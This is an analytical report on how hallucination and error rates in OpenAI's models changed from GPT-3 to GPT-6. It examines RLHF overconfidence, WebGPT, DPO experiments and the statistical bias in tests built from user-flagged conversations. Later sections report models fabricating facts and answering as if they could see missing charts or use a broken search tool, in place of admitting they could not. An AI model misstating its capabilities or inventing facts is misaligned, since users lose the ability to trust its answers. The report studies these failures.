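One likely cause follows from the formulas in the previous section. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and that A is in fact right 60% of the time. Raters who know the truth will then prefer A on 60% of these questions. A reward model with no other evidence learns this rate, so it scores A higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. In the ideal solution, the odds of A against B become

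$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{0.41/\beta}.$$

The probability of A rises from 60% to 69% with $\beta=1$, and to 92% with $\beta=0.2$. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, at which the ideal solution would give A practically every time, although real training stops short of that. But A is still right on only 60% of the questions. So the model can become overconfident even if the raters never make a mistake, because training counts the same evidence twice, once in the base model and once in the reward, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the reward's effect.

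The most probable answer is A both before and after training on human feedback, so an exam score, which depends mostly on which answer ranks first, would hardly change. Abstention depends on the probabilities themselves. If a model gives 92% to answers that are right 60% of the time, its probabilities are much less useful for deciding when it should say "I don't know". The MMLU result doesn't show how GPT-4 expressed uncertainty in conversation, since OpenAI looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters.

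### Using knowledge and adding to it

GPT-4's exam scores stayed the same after RLHF while its TruthfulQA results improved, so the feedback seems to have changed how the model used its knowledge much more than how much it had. Learning many new facts would probably have raised the exam scores too. Using existing knowledge better can improve TruthfulQA results because a model trained on web text has probably seen both the story about coughing and heart attacks and the correction, and only has to favour the correction. In this respect, the question is more like the one about the date of the Forth Bridge than the one about the obscure footbridge.

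The amount of computing used fits this reading. Fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on demonstrations and then applying RLHF took about 65 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a whole day. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by rewording the prompt.

The exams may understate what feedback does for an ordinary user. OpenAI put worked examples before every exam question, which showed the base model how to respond. Without such examples, a base model may reply to a user's question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI left written exam answers out of the comparison because its method would probably have favoured the RLHF model, which was better at following instructions. Multiple-choice exams also don't let a model abstain, so they can't show whether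 it has learned when to decline to answer.

Current models still fail to use facts they have. Besides the questions about scientists, Hu and colleagues wrote 500 about everyday situations, like the one about walking to the car wash. Hardly any of these needs a fact that a large model would lack. The Gemini model they tested got 3.6% wrong, the GPT model 8.8%, the Claude model 16.2% and the DeepSeek model 36.4%. Because the researchers tested only finished models, their results don't show whether feedback made such mistakes rarer or more common.

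### Choosing between answers with sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model show its evidence to make answers on unfamiliar subjects easier for labellers to judge. They connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step the model read a summary of the current page and issued a command, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. Labellers could check the answer against those passages instead of researching the subject themselves.

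The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons of answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They used it for reinforcement learning and for a method called best-of-64, which has the imitation model write 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

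Best-of-64 and reinforcement learning both started from the same imitation model, so their results show what the comparisons added. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers over the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time. Best-of-64 achieved more even though it only selects among answers the model could already write and leaves its parameters unchanged. Part of its advantage may come from the extra browsing, because 64 attempts visit many more websites than one.

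Labellers preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that the comparisons were essential, since a model that only imitates people shouldn't normally beat them, though they allowed that it might if it copied them with fewer lapses. Other raters preferred the model's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, the team removed the model's citations and hired new contractors with minimal instructions, so those raters had less help in judging accuracy.

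All of these figures measure preference, and accuracy was only one of the things labellers judged. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 on both counts. But WebGPT had web search and demonstrations as well as the comparisons, so the improvement can't be credited to feedback alone. Comparing these TruthfulQA scores with InstructGPT's is also risky. People graded WebGPT's answers because the automatic grader was reliable only for answers that resembled GPT-3's. The researchers also cut the answers to 50 tokens, which left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers counted as true.

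### Open models after more preference training

More recent evidence is less favourable. The table gives the hallucination rate for each of the seven open-weight models that Chaduvula and colleagues trained with standard DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for factuality from 0 to 10, and any answer that scored below 5 counted as a hallucination.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
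| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |

The average barely moved, from 22.0% to 22.1%. Only the two models with the highest starting rates improved.

GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so its first training on human feedback could remove many crude mistakes. All seven open models had already been tuned to follow instructions before the experiment, which may have used up the easy gains. The experiment therefore shows what a further round of preference training does, but little about what the first round does.

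The training data also differed, with preferences drawn from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons judged by both people and models. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the rise to judges who reward fluent and confident answers whether or not they are correct. Their variant of DPO swaps the labels wherever the preferred answer is the less factual one and gives extra weight to pairs that differ in accuracy. It produced lower error rates than standard DPO in all seven models, which supports their explanation.

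The tests also differ in what they measure. TruthfulQA concentrates on popular misconceptions, which a model can avoid by favouring the better of two claims it has read. The seven models answered prompts held back from the preference data, and those prompts were not chosen to expose misconceptions. Unlike the two TruthfulQA scores, the hallucination rate doesn't separate abstentions from correct answers, so it can't show whether a model improved by learning when to abstain.

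Whether a model appears to improve can depend on the measure. Standard DPO slightly raised the average factuality scores of Qwen2.5-14B (from 7.80 to 7.90) and Gemma-2-9B (from 8.00 to 8.04), but it also raised their hallucination rates, because a few more answers fell below the cut-off of 5 while others got better.

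## How far have reported error rates fallen from GPT-3 to GPT-6?

OpenAI has reported lower error rates for most of its new models than for the ones they replaced. It has changed its tests so often that no single test covers GPT-3 through GPT-6. The table lists its main results in order of release, except those from user-flagged conversations.

Since 2024 OpenAI has built two kinds of model in parallel. Fast models such as GPT-4o answer at once, while reasoning models such as o1, o3 and o4-mini first write a long internal chain of thought. GPT-5 came in both kinds, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI called them Instant and Thinking. In the table, "ChatGPT prompts" are requests that resemble what people ask ChatGPT, and PersonQA is a set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. Wrong answers are given as a share of all questions, including those the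 model declined to answer. The figures come from OpenAI, except for the rise for GPT-5.1. That comes from an article by Marina Lyubimova on the website Aigazine, which reports the results in OpenAI's system card.

| Model and date | Compared with | Test | Web access | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Internal factual questions | No | Accuracy | 19 percentage points higher |
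| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | GPT-4o | SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers | Fell from 62% to 37% |
| o3, April 2025 | o1 | PersonQA | No | Wrong answers | Rose from 16% to 33% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | o1 | PersonQA | No | Wrong answers | Rose from 16% to 48% |
| gpt-5-main, August 2025 | GPT-4o | ChatGPT prompts | Yes | False claims | Fell from 12.9% to 9.6% |
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT prompts | Yes | Answers with a major error | Fell from 20.6% to 11.6% |
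| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | o3 | ChatGPT prompts | Yes | False claims | Fell from 12.7% to 4.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT prompts | Yes | Answers with a major error | Fell from 22.0% to 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers | Fell from 52% to 47% |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers | Fell from 46% to 40% |
| Fast GPT-5 model, October 2025 update | Its earlier version | SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers | Rose from 49% to 52% |
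| GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | ChatGPT prompts | Yes | Answers with a major error | Rose from 7.3% to 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT prompts | Yes | Answers with an error | Fell from 8.8% to 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT prompts | No | Answers with an error | Fell from 12.7% to 12.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Unnamed earlier models | Medicine, law and finance | Yes | Hallucination rate | 26.8% lower |
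| GPT-5.3 Instant | Unnamed earlier models | Medicine, law and finance | No | Hallucination rate | 19.7% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | Not stated | False claims | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | Not stated | Answers with an error | 62% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | Not stated | Answers with an error | 68% fewer |

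### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 had a 41% rate of made-up material on closed-domain tasks and a 72% rate of false answers on TruthfulQA. The table has no row for GPT-3 because OpenAI did not use these tests for the later comparisons.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* states that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on OpenAI's internal questions designed to trip models up. On its website, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "40% more likely to produce factual responses" than GPT-3.5. If both figures come from the same test, GPT-3.5 answered about 48% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 67%. Wrong answers would then have fallen from about 52% to 33%, a reduction of 36% rather than 40%.

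When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, it reported that GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA questions right and 62% wrong, while GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right and 37% wrong. These results are easier to interpret because both models attempted practically every question, so the whole improvement came from more right answers. By contrast, gpt-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini only because it abstained on half the questions.

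Two months later, error rates rose on PersonQA. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 answered 33% of the questions wrongly, twice the rate of o1, and the smaller o4-mini answered 48% wrongly. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong, but said it needed more research to understand the result. It had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

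The accuracy figures support the explanation for o3, which answered 59% of questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. Assuming that the models abstained on the remaining questions, o1 declined 37% of them and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Under Goldberg's scoring scheme, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, o3 scores higher than o1 only if $c$ is below about 0.7. The older model is therefore the better choice for anyone who gives right and wrong answers equal weight. o4-mini gave fewer right answers than o1, at only 36%, and more wrong ones.

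### GPT-5 with web access

With GPT-5, OpenAI published error rates measured under conditions closer to everyday use. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the system card, shows that the reasoning model improved much more than the fast one. The chart's figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer, of which 1.1 were false, while the newer gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5, of which 0.3 were false, so shorter answers are not the main reason for the improvement.

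The same chart shows that o3, a reasoning model, was no more reliable than the fast GPT-4o. Their claim-level error rates were 12.7% and 12.9%, and o3 had slightly more answers with a major error. Error rates fell sharply from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, but gpt-5-main shows only part of that drop.

A language model with web access graded all these answers. It extracted the factual claims, looked them up and marked minor and major errors. To check the grader, people judged the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. This check could not reveal false statements that the grader had failed to extract. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than people did, but it gave no numbers. If the checked claims were typical, people and the grader disagreed about a larger share of claims than the grader marked as false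 for any of the four models, so the true rates could be well above or below the reported ones. Grader error alone could explain a gap as wide as that between o3's 22.0% and gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% only if the grader treated the two models' answers very differently.

### GPT-5 without web access

On SimpleQA, where the models had no web access, GPT-5 improved much less. Wrong answers fell 6 points from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, almost entirely because abstentions rose from none to 5%. Right answers rose only from 54% to 55%. For gpt-5-main, right answers rose from 44% to 46% and abstentions from 4% to 7%.

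Neither model did better than GPT-4.5 six months earlier, which got 62.5% right and 37% wrong. This comparison is less secure because the figures come from two documents, and GPT-4o's share of wrong answers was 62% in the first and 52% in the second. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest version of each older model, so its results can differ from those published at launch. But a difference of that size would not make the GPT-5 results a clear gain over GPT-4.5. The October 2025 update to the fast model raised its share of wrong answers by another 3 points.

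OpenAI also tested longer answers. LongFact prompts call for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore prompts call for biographies of notable people. The grader, o3, listed every relevant factual claim in an answer, then used a browser to check the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The table shows the claim-level error rates from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

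| Model, without web access | LongFact: concepts | LongFact: objects | FActScore: biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

OpenAI emphasises that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, which is true on all three tests, but o3 was an unusually bad model to compare it with. GPT-4o, released a year before o3, made about a quarter as many errors as o3 in biographies and an even smaller fraction on the other two tests. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking made a third fewer errors in biographies and did slightly worse on both LongFact tests. The fast model, gpt-5-main, did worse than GPT-4o on two of the three tests. Much of GPT-5's improvement on these tests therefore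 reversed the rise in errors that had come with o3 and o4-mini.

The grader probably did not create this pattern, since any tendency of o3 to accept its own false claims would lower its measured error rate rather than raise it. A more serious limitation is that these tests let the model choose which claims to make. A model that sticks to well-known facts about a person will have a lower error rate than one that attempts an obscure date, and the chart does not show how many claims each model made. SimpleQA uses fixed questions, so a model can avoid a hard fact only by abstaining.

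Browsing cut both reasoning models' error rates on biographies, from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The older model, o3, still had a higher error rate with browsing than gpt-5-thinking had without it.

### A rise with GPT-5.1 and a fall with GPT-5.2

Error rates rose from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell with GPT-5.2 Thinking, at least with web access. Lyubimova reports that 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8% of the three models' claims, respectively, contained errors. The shares of answers with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%.

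OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) compares the new model only with GPT-5.1. It reports that answers with errors were 30% less common, at 6.1% instead of 8.8%, when both models could search and used their maximum reasoning effort. If the figures in Lyubimova's article are right, GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate than GPT-5, so about half of that gain only reversed the increase, and GPT-5.2's error rate was about a fifth lower than GPT-5's. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, makes a weaker claim than the announcement, describing GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

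Without search, the share of answers with errors fell only from 12.7% for GPT-5.1 to 12.0%, according to OpenAI. Mashable (2025) reported 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. These are probably the shares of answers with a major error when the models could not browse, since the GPT-5.1 figure matches OpenAI's. If so, GPT-5.1 was more accurate than GPT-5 without web access but less accurate with web access.

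These numbers are not comparable with those from August 2025. In that month's system card, gpt-5-thinking had a claim-level error rate of 4.5%, and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. By December the reported figures for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. The claim-level rate had fallen by three quarters and the share of answers with a major error had risen by half, although it was nominally the same model with the same web access. Changes to the prompts, the grader or the model itself must account for the difference. The drop from 4.5% for GPT-5 in August to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 is 82%, but most of it did not come from the new model.

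OpenAI also sorted the ChatGPT prompts by subject. With browsing enabled, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. Even if only 0.9% of claims were false, an answer with ten claims would have a 9% chance of containing an error, by the formula from the first section.

### Medicine, law and finance

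In 2026 OpenAI began to report results on difficult questions about medicine, law and finance, where a false statement can do the most damage. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports reductions in hallucination rates of 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without, "compared to prior models". It doesn't identify those models or give their rates.

An example in the same announcement shows how a model can go wrong even when the answer is on the web. A user asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which he had signed the previous off-season. GPT-5.3 Instant correctly named Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers.

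The health results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) are less favourable. HealthBench scores answers to 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own list of criteria. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1%, slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant's 55.4%, with answers of almost the same length. It was better at expressing uncertainty where nobody could be certain, but worse at handling possible emergencies. Health answers can lose points for omissions, so a model can make fewer false statements and still score slightly lower.

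In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. Shorter answers are unlikely to explain the drop, at least in medicine. The announcement describes the new model's answers as tighter, but when OpenAI later ran both models on HealthBench, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were longer, averaging 1,922 characters against 1,724.

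GPT-5.5 Instant makes an error in OpenAI's own demonstration of it. A user uploaded algebra containing a mistake and asked whether it looked okay. Both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant first said it was correct, then noticed that the solution did not satisfy the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concluded that there was no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant found the mistake and the right answer.

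Three months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and the smaller Luna. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the share of high-stakes answers with at least one error fell by 68% for Sol and 62% for Luna. The accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), also reports results on prompts from ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, where the error rate fell by roughly 60% for Sol but only about 30% for Luna. An improvement on medical, legal and financial questions therefore does not necessarily carry over to factual questions in general.

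Taken together, these reductions would be very large. If GPT-5.3 Instant cut an error rate by 26.8%, GPT-5.5 Instant cut the remainder by 52.5% and Sol cut what was left by 60%, then

$$0.732 \times 0.475 \times 0.40 \approx 0.14,$$

so about one error in seven would remain. The calculation assumes the same questions, grader, measure and web access at each step, none of which OpenAI confirms. It also gives no level. If 20% of claims had been false at the start, nearly 3% still would be, but if 5% had been, the final rate would be below 1%. OpenAI states that it selects these prompts because models are likely to get them wrong, so even the absolute rates would not show how often an ordinary user meets an error.

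HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, gives absolute scores, but for overall quality rather than errors. After an adjustment for length, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 32.9 out of 100, GPT-5.5 Instant 38.4, Luna 44.1 and Sol 54.0. This ranking agrees with the reported fall in high-stakes errors, but the sizes of the improvements match less closely. GPT-5.5 Instant halved false claims but gained only 5.5 points, while Sol gained almost 16 points over GPT-5.5 Instant.

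### GPT-6 and questions no model can answer

The hallucination section of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, covers only conversations that users had flagged. Astra made fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. The section gives no new figures for medicine, law and finance or for SimpleQA. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reports 64.7 for Astra and 60.5 for Sol. Sol's score is higher than the 54.0 above because the earlier figure was for a different version of the model, the one for ChatGPT.

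Another kind of test measures whether a model admits when it has no means of answering a question. One version removes the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. In August 2025, o3 answered as if it could see the missing chart 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing images and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, so a large improvement on this test was to be expected.

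The failure rate rose again in OpenAI's results from December, from about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 54% for GPT-5.2 Thinking when the prompt left the form of the answer open, and to 89% when it set strict requirements, such as giving only an integer. OpenAI attributed part of the rise to these requirements, because the model prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. The requirements can't explain the whole rise, since the rate also rose without them.

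When the search tool was broken instead, the failure rate dropped from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking and stayed low, at about 9%, for both GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. In a similar test in 2026, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was more than ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention that it could not search.

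## Do the mistakes that users report get corrected?

OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which ChatGPT users flagged a factual error. Its newer models make fewer errors on this test than the models they replaced, in some cases far fewer. But OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had failed on them, so a lower error rate doesn't prove that the reports led to the corrections, or even that the newer models are more accurate.

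### How the test works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes both a response-level error rate, which counts any factual error, and the share of answers that repeat the specific error the user flagged.

For example, a user might ask for a short history of the Forth Bridge and flag the answer because it gave 1882 as the opening year. If a newer model gives 1882 again, it fails on both measures. If it gives the correct year, 1890, but names the wrong engineer, it avoids the flagged error but still gives a faulty answer. If it declines to answer, it passes on both measures.

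OpenAI uses a language model with web access to mark errors made by the fast models in ChatGPT, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports error rates per claim and per response. OpenAI does not explain how it identifies repeated errors or say whether anyone first checks that the user was right. If a user flagged a true statement by mistake, a model that correctly repeated it could appear to repeat an error.

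OpenAI expects the error rates on this test to be much higher than those in ordinary conversations, because the test consists of cases that are especially likely to produce false statements.

### Results from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6

The table lists OpenAI's results for 2026 in order of release. OpenAI changed both the measure and the comparison model between releases, and it describes several results only as "slightly" or "substantially" better.

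| Model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Unnamed earlier models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web access, 9.6% fewer without |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, answers with an error 3% less common |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
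| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, significantly fewer repeats |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, fewer repeats |
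| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | Substantially fewer errors, fewer repeats |

More than half of GPT-5.3 Instant's improvement disappeared when the model couldn't use the web, so much of the gain probably came from better use of search results. This fits OpenAI's announcement, which describes the model as better at combining what it finds online with what it has already learned.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 improved much more per claim than per answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's claims were a third less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The figure for GPT-5.5 is harder to read. If its claims were literally 23% more likely to be correct, no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims can have been correct, because otherwise GPT-5.5 would score above 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the claims were 23% less likely to be false. On that reading,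 and if both comparisons used the same conversations and grader, the share of false claims fell by nearly half over the two releases:

$$0.67\times0.77\approx0.52.$$

Over these two releases, the share of answers with an error fell by only about a fifth ($0.82\times0.97\approx0.80$), partly because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. Users who report an error want the next answer to be right, so this drop matters more to them than the much larger drop in the share of claims that were wrong.

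GPT-5.6 Sol has two very different results because OpenAI tested two versions of it against two different models. In the July test, Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, a reasoning model. In the August test, an updated version made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, which runs at a low reasoning effort and was therefore probably easier to improve on.

OpenAI found that GPT-6's improvements were largest at very low reasoning settings, where the model answers almost at once. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra therefore narrows when both reason for longer. Sol may already be able to avoid some of the mistakes that Astra avoids immediately, if it reasons for longer.

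Another set of figures for Astra is easy to confuse with these. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rates in OpenAI's launch post changed on release day. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, before both later returned to their original values. These rates don't appear to come from flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%.

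Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. It isn't clear which test they meant, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of flagged conversations either. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of a small difference, such as GPT-5.5's 3%, might be due to chance.

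### Fewer repeats, but other errors remain

The test needs two measures because an answer can avoid a reported mistake and still contain others. In the July result, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the errors that users had flagged significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did, but it made only slightly fewer errors overall.

Suppose, for example, that an older model repeats the flagged error in 40% of conversations and independently makes some other error in 50%. It then gives a faulty answer in $1-0.6\times0.5=70\%$ of conversations. If a newer model halves the repeats to 20% but makes other errors just as often, it still gives a faulty answer in 60%, so halving the repeats cuts the share of faulty answers by only a seventh.

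One possible reason is that users flag only the errors they notice. The person asking about the Forth Bridge may know when it opened but not who designed it. If a developer corrects what users report, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that users miss. Reports could then become rarer while many answers are still wrong.

Another possibility is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the flagged conversations, but it doesn't disclose whether it did. The card's section on training mentions only "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could include flagged conversations or just ordinary ones. OpenAI does say that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", but that passage is about tone, relevance and conversational flow. OpenAI has trained on such feedback before, using flagged conversations for GPT-4's reward models and thumbs-up and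 thumbs-down ratings as a reward in 2025.

OpenAI also doesn't state whether it keeps the test conversations out of the training data, as InstructGPT's developers did. If the conversations are in the training data, a model can pass by memorizing corrected answers, and a fall in repeats could reflect many separate corrections and little general improvement. Such corrections would produce a much lower repeat rate and a nearly unchanged error rate. But the way OpenAI chose the conversations could produce the same pattern without any training on the reports.

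### Would an equally accurate model look better?

If an old model is wrong 10% of the time on half of all prompts and 50% of the time on the rest, its average error rate is 30%. Users who give it 500 prompts of each kind and report every error will report 50 errors on the easier prompts and 250 on the harder ones, so the test contains 300 prompts.

If the old model answers those 300 prompts again, it won't fail every time, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. It gets 5 of the 50 easier prompts and 125 of the 250 harder ones wrong, an error rate of 130 out of 300, or 43%. That is well above its true average because most of these prompts come from areas where it is weak.

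A new model with the same 30% average but unrelated weak spots would get only 90 of the 300 prompts wrong. It would appear to make 31% fewer errors without being any more accurate. In general, if $p$ is the old model's error rate on a prompt and $q$ is the new model's, and users are equally likely to report any error, their expected error rates on the flagged prompts are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\mathbb{E}[pq]}{\mathbb{E}[p]},$$

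where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the original prompts. The result for the new model depends on how far its weak spots overlap with the old model's. Every new model in the table below is wrong on 30% of all prompts, just like the old one.

| New model's weak spots | Error rate on flagged prompts | Apparent fall in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old model's | 43% | None |
| Same on half of the prompts, unrelated on the rest | 37% | 15% |
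| Unrelated | 30% | 31% |
| Exactly reversed | 17% | 62% |

Successive GPT models probably make many of the same mistakes, since obscure facts are hard for all of them, so the true effect should usually be smaller than 31%. Still, the apparent improvement in this simple example is close to the 33% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4's claims and the 37.3% it reported for GPT-5.5 Instant's. Those figures alone are therefore not enough to show that the new models were more accurate.

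The effect on repeated errors is likely to be stronger. There are many ways to get a fact wrong, so an equally inaccurate model will often give a different wrong answer, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each time for Adam Kalai's birthday. If the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5, a model no better than GPT-5.5 could repeat far fewer of them just by making different mistakes, and that would look much like the July result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

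OpenAI avoids the crudest form of this problem by taking its comparison figures from recent versions of the older models, not from the original answers. Users had reported every original answer in the test as wrong, so almost any new model would look good compared with those answers. In the example, this lowers the old model's error rate from 100% to 43%, which is still higher than 30%.

Whether the design removes the rest of the advantage depends on which models made the flagged errors. OpenAI says the conversations came from users of its "prior models", but doesn't name the models or give dates. If all the reports concern models older than both models being compared, the test isn't built from either model's own failures. The newer model might still have a small advantage if the older one shares more weaknesses with the reported models. If many of the reports concern the older model itself,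 the test is biased against it.

The best evidence on whether reported mistakes get corrected comes from the August update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested the new models, including Sol and Luna, on flagged conversations, fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and high-stakes questions. Sol's error rate fell by roughly 60% on all three sets, and Luna's fell by roughly 30% on the flagged and fact-heavy conversations.

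The improvements were about the same on the flagged conversations as on the fact-heavy ones, so selection probably had little effect on this comparison. If the effect had been as strong as in the example with unrelated weak spots, a true improvement of 60% would have looked like 72% on the flagged conversations, and one of 30% like 52%. The similar results also make it less likely that Sol and Luna did well on the flagged conversations mainly by remembering corrected answers. GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both improved less on flagged conversations than on high-stakes questions, which supports the same conclusions.

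This check is imperfect because OpenAI says it chose all three sets to be difficult but doesn't say whether older models' failures influenced the choice. The check also doesn't cover the other comparisons, because the announcement of GPT-5.4 and the hallucination sections for the July version of GPT-5.6 and for GPT-6 give results only for flagged conversations.

A random sample of conversations would avoid the problem. OpenAI uses such samples to look for deceptive behaviour, including made-up facts. On prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, it found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, though it suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of fabricated facts as very low, but said its grader for that category was less precise than its other graders. These results are too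 uncertain to show that the models got worse, but they also don't confirm the improvement seen in flagged conversations.

OpenAI could also run its test in reverse, by collecting the prompts on which users report errors in a new model and giving them to the old one. If each model did better on the other's failures, the apparent improvement would come largely from the choice of prompts. If the new model did better even on the prompts it had failed, that would be strong evidence that it was more accurate.

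### Correcting a single fact about a person

An average improvement does little to help someone if ChatGPT keeps making the same false statement about them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has challenged OpenAI under this law in two cases.

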